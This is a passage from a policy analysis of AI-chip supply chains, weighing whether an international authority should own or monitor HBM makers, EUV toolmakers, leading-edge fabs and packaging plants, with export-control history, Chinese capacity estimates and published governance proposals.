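Most HBM revenue in the second quarter still came from HBM3E. SK Hynix (2026) reports that its HBM4 shipments began in earnest in the third quarter and expects them to overtake HBM3E in the fourth. Micron had shipped more than $1 billion of HBM4 by June (김, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”*). Also in June, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung had all qualified to supply HBM4.

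An authority that bought only today's leading HBM supplier might soon own the second-largest, because the ranking can change quickly. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) shows SK Hynix's share of DRAM revenue falling from 39% to 26% in the year to the second quarter. Counterpoint's research director expects Samsung to lead the HBM market in 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

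The shortage also affects ordinary memory. DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, up 369% from a year earlier, mainly because prices rose. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that SK Hynix told analysts its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. Long-term contracts with 14 customers already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. The company benefits if customers believe this, but they have signed contracts that typically last five years.

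New plants will add supply only gradually. SK Hynix plans to run the first phase of its Yongin site at full scale in 2027, and Micron expects to ship from a new plant in Tongluo, Taiwan, by mid-2027. Counterpoint does not expect most of the big new fabs to start until 2028.

Customers are getting more stacks from the same supply of HBM dies by ordering shorter ones. NVIDIA has reportedly moved some orders from 12 layers to 8. The dies in 100 12-layer stacks are enough for 150 8-layer stacks. A shorter stack has the same number of data wires, so it loses capacity but little or no bandwidth. An authority that limited only the number of memory dies would therefore allow up to 50% more accelerators, each with less memory, so it would have to limit the number of stacks instead.

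### Memory fabs, stacking lines or both

An authority could own the fabs that make the memory dies, the lines that stack them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or both. Owning the fabs would give it more lasting control, but would also make it responsible for supplying memory for the world's phones, computers and cars. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together earn 88% of DRAM revenue, and HBM is only part of their business. In a shortage, every member government would want the authority to favour its own companies.

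Owning only the stacking lines would avoid most of that. The authority would buy dies from the memory makers and decide how many stacks to build and who gets them. It could stop deliveries in a day, and accelerator production would fall as soon as the packaging plants ran out of stacks. Stopping wafers in the memory fabs would take much longer to have an effect, because HBM takes about half a year to go from blank wafer to finished stack.

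The stacking lines depend on the fabs, which make the through-silicon vias. If the authority withheld stacks for long, a memory maker could build another line for the dies it was no longer selling. Such a line would be hard to run well but easier to build than a DRAM fab. An authority that wanted control for more than a year or two would need either an enforceable ban on new stacking lines or ownership of the fabs.

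The memory makers might accept a limit on HBM more readily than expected, because they could earn a great deal by using the same wafers for ordinary memory. Herald Business reports that ordinary DRAM prices surged in the second quarter of 2026, while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier. By Micron's three-to-one ratio, each gigabyte of HBM they gave up would free enough silicon for about three gigabytes of DDR5, which phone and computer makers would welcome. However, HBM prices have since started to catch up. AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory, so a limit on accelerators would eventually reduce demand for both.

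The authority could count stacks exactly, but it could only estimate the number of accelerators, because Rubin uses eight stacks and other designs use fewer or more. It would also have to guard against theft. A stack covers little more than a square centimetre and is less than a millimetre thick, so 10,000 of them, enough for 1,250 Rubins, take up about a litre before packing.

### The 2024 export controls and the stocks built up before them

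The United States began controlling exports of HBM as a separate product in December 2024. The rule covers memory with more than 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). An HBM3E stack has about 10, and the graphics memory on the RTX 5090 has less than 1, so the threshold separates HBM from other memory fairly clearly. The rule also applies to HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, because their production depends on American technology.

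Chinese buyers had months of warning before the United States restricted HBM exports. Press reports in August 2024 described Huawei and Baidu stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of the controls. The US government released the rule on 2 December but did not require compliance with the HBM controls until 31 December, as Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) explains. This gave buyers four more weeks to take deliveries.

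SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its 910C accelerators at eight stacks each, though no official count exists. If the estimate is right, the 812,000 accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025 would have used only half of the stock, even at eight stacks each. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's view that Huawei would still be using old Samsung parts in 2026. The controls therefore took well over a year to have much effect on Huawei's output. An authority would face the same problem if governments debated its creation in public, because buyers could stockpile HBM for years before it took over.

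Some HBM has also reached China since the controls began. The controls apply to HBM sold on its own, and SemiAnalysis described intermediaries getting around them by attaching stacks to a cheap logic die with weak solder, so that the buyer could remove them. Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. The H200 accelerators that the United States licensed for China in 2026 also contain HBM, but using it in another chip would mean taking apart an expensive accelerator.

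The United States has changed other rules since then but kept the controls on HBM. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had asked the United States to relax them as part of a trade deal, which suggests how much the shortage mattered to Beijing. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for AI chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the licence requirement does not cover HBM itself. The same rule gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip is not an AI chip, which could make it harder for a front company to have HBM packaged abroad.

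### What CXMT and Huawei can make

No Chinese firm was making HBM in volume as of autumn 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT has come closest. It has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and planned to begin limited production by the end of the year. In tests, the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. CXMT is going ahead despite low yields because customers can't get enough HBM elsewhere.

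CXMT already has the ordinary memory fabs that HBM requires. Its three fabs can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and the fabs it is building or planning could raise its total above 600,000, not far below Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. It prints its newest dies without EUV. An authority that owned the other three makers' fabs could not reduce this capacity. CXMT mainly lacks the skill to make dies that run fast enough for HBM and to stack them.

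Learning to make HBM well takes time even with the best equipment. Samsung had made HBM for years when it announced its 12-layer HBM3E in February 2024, but it took about 18 more months to satisfy NVIDIA. CXMT's customers are less demanding because they have so few alternatives, and they can give CXMT feedback on a product that NVIDIA would reject.

CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives its capacity as 30,000 "units" a month, which could mean either stacks or wafers. If the units are stacks, the plant could supply only 45,000 accelerators a year at eight stacks each. If they are wafers with about 500 dies each, and a quarter of the plant's eight-layer stacks work, it could supply about 700,000. Output also depends on how soon the plant reaches full capacity, so forecasts of Chinese HBM for 2027 are very uncertain.

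The memory shortage is helping to pay for this expansion. CXMT made a profit of ¥132 billion ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. Apple has reportedly been lobbying the Trump administration for permission to use CXMT's chips. If an authority raised memory prices by restricting ordinary DRAM along with HBM, CXMT would have more money to invest, and more foreign buyers would be looking for another supplier.

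Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it. In March 2026 it launched the Atlas 350, a card built on its 950PR accelerator, with 112 gigabytes of memory that Huawei calls HBM. Huawei gives the bandwidth as up to 1.6 terabytes a second, so the model in the earlier example would need at least 44 milliseconds per token, about 14 times as long as on Rubin. The export controls did not stop Huawei from finding a source for this memory, whether or not it counts as HBM.

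### Memory or logic dies

Recent evidence suggests that memory is the main limit on how many good accelerators China can make. Reuters' sources say that Chinese AI chipmakers have struggled to get enough advanced memory to increase output. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs complicated their plans. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI reach the same conclusion by comparing supplies of HBM and logic dies.

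Which component limits production depends partly on whether one counts accelerators or computing power, because weaker logic dies also reduce computing power. It can also differ between firms. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that only about 20% of Cambricon's best dies worked, and Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, so it may run short of logic dies even when Huawei does not.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that there will be enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 Huawei accelerators in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with reports that CXMT was only starting limited HBM3E production late in the year. Some of the difference could come from Huawei's unnamed supplier or from older types of HBM, since CXMT has also supplied Huawei with samples of HBM3. If Epoch AI's estimate is too high, memory is an even tighter limit than the institute thinks.

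### Accelerators that use other memory

A country short of HBM can build accelerators around LPDDR5X, the memory used in phones. The Chinese company Axera does this with its AX8860P, a chip for running trained models. CXMT makes LPDDR5X rated at up to 10.7 gigabits a second per wire. With 512 wires, an accelerator could read 0.68 terabytes a second, and the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 100 milliseconds per token. This might be fast enough for one reader, but it would be slow for a program that has to generate thousands of tokens before it acts.

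Splitting the model over several chips makes up for slower memory. Fifteen such accelerators, each reading a fifteenth of the parameters at the same time, would have slightly more total bandwidth than one with eight HBM3E stacks. But they would have to exchange results. A typical model of this size has 80 layers and needs about two exchanges per layer. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, they would add 1.6 milliseconds to the roughly 7 milliseconds spent reading. At 50 microseconds each, they would more than double the total time.

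The 15 accelerators would also need at least 15 logic dies, more power and more network equipment. In the output model, this bypass makes up for a shortage of memory by using more logic silicon. It suits a country with spare logic wafers, which SMIC may have, but would do little for a country short of both memory and logic silicon.

Another approach bonds DRAM directly onto the logic die, connecting the two with thousands of very short wires. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer, is working on this. In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, claimed that Chinese 14-nanometre logic bonded to 18-nanometre DRAM could rival NVIDIA's 4-nanometre chips. No independent test has confirmed this. The bonded memory has to fit over the logic die, which limits its capacity, and DRAM loses data faster when the logic beneath it gets hot. But the approach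 could be important for China because it uses processes that Chinese fabs already have and needs neither EUV nor HBM.

Chips like those from Groq and Cerebras avoid HBM by building memory into the logic die. This memory holds little data because each bit usually takes six transistors, compared with one transistor and a capacitor in DRAM. The chips therefore need far more logic silicon, which an owner of the leading-edge fabs could withhold.

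### Taking over three competing firms

To control the HBM market, the authority would need all three firms. South Korea's consent alone could bring it SK Hynix and Samsung, which earn more than 80% of HBM revenue, but Micron would then be free to raise its prices and expand. NVIDIA already uses Micron's HBM4, so it could buy more without redesigning an accelerator, whereas moving from TSMC to another foundry would require a redesign. To include Micron, the authority would need the agreement of the United States, and of Japan and Taiwan, where Micron makes its HBM.

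Because three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the authority could take over one first, learn how to run it, and rely on the other two if output fell. A failed takeover of ASML or TSMC would threaten nearly the whole world supply of its product at once. The authority could keep the three firms' production processes separate, and combining them would be risky. Each firm has spent many years matching its memory dies, base dies and bonding method to one another, so engineers could not simply move SK Hynix's dies to Samsung's stacking lines if SK Hynix's own lines had problems.

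Samsung's memory business would be the most awkward to separate, because the company also makes phones, televisions and logic chips, and its memory and foundry businesses share sites and staff. SK Hynix makes almost nothing but memory and would be easier to buy whole. Its third-quarter dividend of 14 trillion won, at 20,000 won a share, implies about 700 million shares, which were worth about $780 billion at the closing price on 28 October 2026. That is only about three times its annualized third-quarter operating profit, so investors evidently expect the boom to fade. An authority that bought now could end up with a much less profitable business.

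The authority would also have to match what memory makers pay during a boom. SK Hynix plans to pay employees about 10 trillion won ($7.5 billion) in repurchased shares, or more than $200,000 each for a workforce of about 35,000. If the authority paid ordinary civil-service salaries, it would soon lose staff, and CXMT would want to hire them. South Korean prosecutors have already charged former Samsung employees with passing DRAM technology to CXMT, including process steps that one of them had copied out by hand.

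Some of the plants are in China, including the Wuxi fab where SK Hynix makes much of its ordinary DRAM. If the authority took over the whole company while China stayed outside the authority, China could seize the fab and gain its machines and experienced DRAM engineers. The authority could leave Wuxi out of the purchase, but SK Hynix's former owners would then still have a working DRAM fab and a reason to start making HBM there.

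## Owning one stage, owning several, or monitoring them

HBM limits China's output of good accelerators more than any other part in 2026, but that alone does not make HBM production the best stage to own. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against ranking companies at different stages by one measure. Revenue, capacity, technical skill and control of an irreplaceable input are different kinds of importance, so the table shows them separately.

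| | EUV tools | Leading-edge fabs | Advanced packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner controls | Growth of capacity; service for about 300 delivered tools | Which designs are printed and how many; TSMC has 85–95% of capacity | Which accelerators are finished; TSMC's forecast share for 2027 is 86% | How many stacks exist; three firms make almost all |
| Time until supply falls | Years if it refuses sales; months to two years if it stops service | About ten weeks, if it also withholds finished wafers | Within about ten weeks | Weeks if it withholds stacks; half a year if it stops memory wafers |
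| Specific to AI? | No | Yes, design by design | Yes, for packages with HBM | Stacks yes, memory fabs no |
| Replication by outsiders | China: probably early or middle 2030s | Five to seven years for a new process; SMIC makes older ones | Two or three years; China has lines already | CXMT is starting, with low yields |
| Bypass | Multi-patterning with DUV | More dies from an older process | Graphics memory, or memory on the logic die | Phone memory |
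| Handover | One firm with 5,100 suppliers | Hardest; about $1.9 trillion for TSMC alone | Easier, but tied to the fabs | Three firms, four governments |

These times assume that buyers have no stockpiles. Huawei's stocks of TSMC dies and Samsung HBM lasted well over a year.

Owning packaging would give the authority quick results, but others could copy it within a few years. EUV tools are very hard to copy, but if the authority only stopped selling them, it would wait years for much effect. Owning the leading-edge fabs would give it both quick results and lasting control, but it would have to take over the most difficult plants in the industry and supply most of the world's advanced chips. HBM falls between these options because its stacking lines are much like packaging plants, while the memory fabs behind them are more like logic fabs.

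### Rankings for three purposes

| Purpose | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping world output | Fabs | HBM | Packaging | ASML |
| Denying accelerators to China | HBM | ASML | Fabs | Packaging |
| Knowing where new accelerators go | Packaging | Fabs | HBM | ASML |

The fabs are the best stage to own for capping world output, because their owner can set the number of AI dies and still print phone chips. Their owner would also see designs like those of Groq and Cerebras, which an owner of HBM or packaging would miss. If the cap had to last only a year or two, owning packaging would work nearly as well, and the authority could take it over with much less risk. ASML is the worst choice because, even on cautious assumptions, a third of the tools it has already delivered could print the dies for nearly 19 million Rubins a year.

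Denying accelerators to a state without a chip industry is easy, because it has to import them. China is harder because it makes its own, and ownership would add less to existing export controls than one might expect. Of the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only 80,000 will use HBM smuggled in after 2025. Taking over all three HBM makers in January 2026 and stopping every leak would therefore have cut Huawei's output that year by about 5% at most. If the authority had owned them before Huawei began stockpiling in 2024, it could also have prevented the 430,000 accelerators that use older foreign HBM. The two groups together are a third of the total, though Huawei might have built some of them with slower memory instead.

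HBM may not remain the best stage to own for long, because by 2028 memory will probably limit Huawei less and logic dies more. SMIC prints those dies with DUV tools that ASML often services, so ASML could then become the better purchase. At either stage, ownership would have one advantage over export controls, because no single government could reverse the authority's decisions.

Packaging is the best stage for tracking where accelerators go because that is where each one becomes a single countable object. But the packaging plant's records show only where accelerators are first shipped. NVIDIA's partners assemble servers in hundreds of factories, and buyers can resell what they receive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of custody in which each chip would get a cryptographic identifier when it is made, and a central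 registry would record every later transfer. The authority would need people in the packaging plant to start such a record, but would not need to own the plant.

An authority could not locate the accelerators already sold by owning one or more stages of production or by keeping a registry of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could place only 15% of the total in particular facilities. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than existing ones.

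### Whether a "red light" could work for chips

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a "red light" rule under which any uranium mine outside the agency would be a violation. That rule would have harmed few people, because uranium had few commercial uses. The same rule for leading-edge fabs would affect nearly everyone with a phone. The authority would have to take over or close Samsung's and Intel's fabs and make the chips their customers need.

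It would also be hard to decide which fabs the rule covered. SMIC makes Huawei's dies on a 7-nanometre process with the same kind of DUV tool that other fabs use for ordinary chips. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement restricts chip sales to states that do not join, count every chip made on a 28-nanometre or better process as "advanced". Fabs use such processes to make huge numbers of chips for cars, televisions and wireless devices. A warning triggered by all of these fabs would not show which ones were making AI chips. Warnings based on memory fabs or DUV tools would have the same problem.

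Three narrower activities could be reserved for the authority without closing ordinary chipmaking: building EUV tools, stacking HBM, and joining HBM to logic dies.

Building EUV tools is the stage most like mining uranium. ASML is the only commercial maker, so a ban on everyone else would close no existing business, provided the authority kept supplying the fabs. Any tool outside a declared fab would be a clear violation. When Washington suspected in June 2026 that a tool had reached China, the only question was whether it was there. But a prototype fits inside a laboratory, and China's was already producing EUV light when Reuters reported on it. The authority would also get no warning if a state printed AI dies with DUV.

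China would have to give up its EUV project, while the authority's tools would all derive from those of ASML, a Dutch company. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use the nuclear precedent, cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the 1946 plan. The authority could meet part of the objection by giving China a share in running ASML and access to its tools, but the United States has spent years trying to prevent that.

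A ban on stacking HBM outside the authority would leave the ordinary memory fabs open, since nearly all HBM goes into AI chips. The ban would have to define HBM carefully, because some high-capacity server memory is also made of stacked dies with vertical connections. It could follow the American export rule, which uses bandwidth per square millimetre. A ban on joining HBM to logic dies would be narrower still. Apart from AI chips, it would affect a few chips for networks and scientific computing, which the authority could package itself.

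Nobody can see a violation of either of these bans from outside. TSMC put a large packaging plant into a former display factory, and a stacking line would not need a distinctive building either. An inspector who got inside could easily identify a violation, because any unauthorised HBM line would break the rule. But someone would first have to find the line, whereas the 1946 plan relied on violations being hard to hide.

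A complete halt would be easier to detect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a "Chip Production Moratorium" under which the world would stop making new cutting-edge chips. It argues that rival states could easily check this themselves, and suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab is shut. These methods can distinguish an idle fab from a working one, but they can hardly show whether a working fab is making phone chips or AI dies. To get a clear signal from outside, governments would have to stop phone chip production as well.

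### Combining stages

An authority that owned both ASML and TSMC would control many of the tools ASML has already delivered, because they are in TSMC's fabs. This would close the largest gap in owning ASML alone. The authority could also refuse tools to newcomers such as Rapidus and Terafab. TSMC's fabs would gain a secure source of the service engineers and spare parts that every fab needs.

Samsung and Intel would still have enough capacity to undo a limit on AI chips, but the authority could use their dependence on its service engineers to make them accept the limit.

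This combination would require two very difficult handovers at once. The authority would need the consent of both Taiwan and the Netherlands, and Germany and the United States could obstruct it through ASML's suppliers. The authority would also have a conflict of interest, because Samsung and Intel would buy their most important machines from the owner of their main competitor. They would suspect favouritism whenever a delivery was late, and might respond by financing a second toolmaker, which would weaken the authority's control in the long run.

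Fabs and packaging are a more natural pair. TSMC already runs both, so buying its packaging plants along with its fabs would not require another government's consent and would add a business with about a tenth of TSMC's revenue. The authority could track each die from wafer to finished accelerator in one set of records, and dies would not pile up in another company's fab when the authority stopped packaging. It would also not need a contract on who pays for a ruined batch. ASE, Amkor and Intel could still build packaging lines, but they would have to get their AI dies from the authority or from the few fabs it did not own.

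If the authority owned HBM production as well as the fabs, HBM would be harder to bypass, because most ways around it use extra logic silicon, which the fabs make. But China is developing its own HBM and logic dies, and the authority would have to take over three more companies.

A cheaper arrangement would be to own one stage and monitor the rest. Suppose the authority owned TSMC's packaging plants and kept inspectors in the logic fabs and at the HBM makers. Anyone who wanted to build 10,000 Rubins in secret would need 20,000 logic dies and 80,000 HBM stacks, usually from different companies. If the inspectors at each had a one in five chance of missing the theft, and the two chances were independent, both would miss it only one time in 25. (The odds are invented, and a thief who used phone memory would have to get past only the inspectors in the fab.)

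Owning packaging plants would also let the authority act on what its inspectors found. If a fab could not explain 50,000 missing dies, the authority could stop packaging for the customer concerned until someone accounted for them. This would work for as long as the customer could not get its chips packaged elsewhere, which might be two or three years.

Monitoring would take far fewer people than ownership. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant fabs. Even with 50 inspectors at each, the authority would need fewer than 1,000 people at the fabs, while ASML alone has more than 44,000 employees. The inspectors would be hard to recruit, but they would not have to run production.

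### What published proposals ask for

Recent proposals for AI agreements name many of the same stages, but most would leave the plants with their present owners. The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is one of the most detailed. Under its Article VI, inspectors would monitor chip production from the logic and memory fabs through testing and packaging to assembly. The notes add EUV tools as a key input to monitor. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

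Article VI would also let the agreement's Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow old chips to be replaced and the total to grow modestly, but keep countries from accumulating enough to build dangerous AI quickly after leaving the agreement. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would then have to check that the fabs had closed or were making only other chips. So the agreement would have two of an owner's main powers, setting output and stopping it, without running a fab.

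Al Ramiah and colleagues start further back in the supply chain. They propose an international register of critical equipment and materials in three tiers:

- Tier 1 has EUV tools, chip design software, inspection machines, and key optics and lasers, with Zeiss and Cymer as examples.
- Tier 2 has masks, special gases, light-sensitive films and high-purity quartz.
- Tier 3 has the machines for advanced packaging and HBM.

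The list includes quartz and design software, which would be poor choices for an authority to own. But a register can cover many weak chokepoints at little cost, and it may reveal buyers who need suspicious amounts of several items at once.

The same paper proposes production quotas. Governments would divide them among their chipmakers and issue licences, and the chipmakers would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two models: the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs, and the oil exporters' group OPEC. OPEC's members have often exceeded their quotas, and a government that licenses its own chipmakers would also be tempted to let them produce too much. An authority that ran the fabs would not have to rely on national regulators to enforce quotas, though its member governments could still push it to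 raise output.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to states that had failed to meet an international agency's safeguards. Belfield names wafers, design software, EUV tools and advanced optics as chokepoints for the export controls that would support the agreement. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency that would oversee the use of AI chips, with hardware that reports how much computation each owner has done.

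| Proposal | Production stages or inputs named | Power sought |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Fabs | Inspect, then track each chip |
| *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | Fabs, EUV tools, materials | Inspect, restrict inputs, shut down |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Tools, materials, design software, packaging and HBM equipment | Register, license, set quotas |
| Scher and colleagues | Logic, HBM, testing, packaging, assembly; EUV tools | Monitor, cap output, halt, approve transfers |
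| Belfield | Wafers, design software, EUV tools, optics | Control exports |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | All four candidate stages | Track chips, control transfers, halt |

Fewer proposals would limit chip production than would track chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six would track chip production and seven would keep a registry of where chips are. Three included fab inspections, and only two included production caps or export controls on fab equipment.

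One proposed international monopoly covers AI models instead of chips. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would give a single international facility the exclusive right to train AI systems using more than a set amount of computing power. To protect this monopoly, member states would control exports of accelerators, their designs and the equipment to make them, and could keep a directory of chips. Chip plants would keep their current owners. The equivalent under the 1946 plan would be international ownership of the last step and monitoring of the mines.

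Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, come closer to the 1946 idea. They compare ways of governing technologies that have military uses, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* credits them with explicitly reviving the Acheson-Lilienthal concept of international control. They argue that governance below the national level fails when people gain more from harmful actions than they lose through others' disapproval. This is a good reason for binding rules, but anyone arguing for international ownership of chip plants must also show that an owner could do something that inspectors with strong legal powers could not.

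Ownership would also make disagreement more damaging. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council, which can make new decisions only by consensus. If they could not agree on a cap, companies would keep making chips under the existing rules, but if they jointly owned TSMC and could not agree on who should get its wafers, Apple and the carmakers might get none. An authority that owned fabs would therefore need standing rules for allocating wafers, and managers who could apply them without asking the council each time.

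### The case for monitoring and the 1946 reply

The best argument for monitoring is that governments could still stop production if monitoring failed. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a halt would be feasible because there are only a handful of leading-edge fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers. A treaty could make the halt almost automatic. Scher and colleagues mention that American slaughterhouses are not allowed to operate unless government inspectors are present. If the same rule applied to fabs, a company that expelled its inspectors would immediately lose its right to make chips.

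Monitoring could also start sooner. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the technology for three tasks as ready now: tracking chip shipments, spotting new fabs and confirming that a fab has shut down. It rates fab inspections as needing significant work, but preparing them would probably take less time than negotiating the purchase of TSMC.

Taiwan is also easier to include in a monitoring system. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues note that it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. It would let inspectors into TSMC's fabs without settling Taiwan's legal status or asking Taiwan to give up its most important company.

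An inspectorate can adapt more easily than an owner when the industry spreads out. Barnett warns that new production would become much harder to track if it were less concentrated, and the number of packaging plants is already growing. If ASE opened another plant, an inspectorate could send a few more inspectors, but an owner would have to buy the plant or stop it from opening to get the same coverage.

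An authority that only monitors production can't tell what the chips do once they are installed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to build checks on chip use into hardware and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Circuits that count a chip's calculations, for example, might take a year and a half to four years to develop and another four to become common. One design would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. In total, that is less than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100. An authority that owned the fabs could refuse to make any AI chip without these blocks, but a licensing body could set the same condition.

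The 1946 consultants argued against monitoring alone because they thought an agency that only policed others would fall behind technically. In a fab, a company could exploit that weakness by underreporting its yield. If 60% of the dies on 10,000 Rubin wafers worked and the company reported 55%, it could hide 31,000 good dies, enough for up to 15,500 accelerators. An engineer who ran the line would probably find the extra defects suspicious, but an inspector who had never run one might believe the company if it blamed a new process.

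Inspectors would also have to adapt to new products. They could no longer rely on HBM to recognise an accelerator if designers instead bonded ordinary memory directly onto the logic die, and methods for counting packages on round wafers might need to change if the industry moved to rectangular panels.

Despite these problems, inspectors have some advantages over an owner. They would see yields at TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and could ask for an explanation if one company's reject rate was much higher than the others'. They could also test a sample of the rejected dies and watch the company destroy the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency's record suggests that an agency can inspect plants usefully without running them.

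The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on making AI-relevant chips and on designing better ones. If the technology changed more slowly, inspectors would have less to keep up with. But the same research also improves phones and computers, so the restriction would slow their progress too, and it would be hard to enforce in states outside the agreement. The 1946 plan instead called for the international agency to be technically ahead of everyone else.

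The authority could get much of that expertise without owning a whole stage. Imec, a research centre in Belgium, develops chip processes on its own pilot line with the leading chipmakers and toolmakers, and does not compete with them in selling chips. An authority with a similar line could train its inspectors there and see many new methods years before they reached volume production. It would learn less about the everyday problems of a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, so it would also have to hire people who had worked in one.
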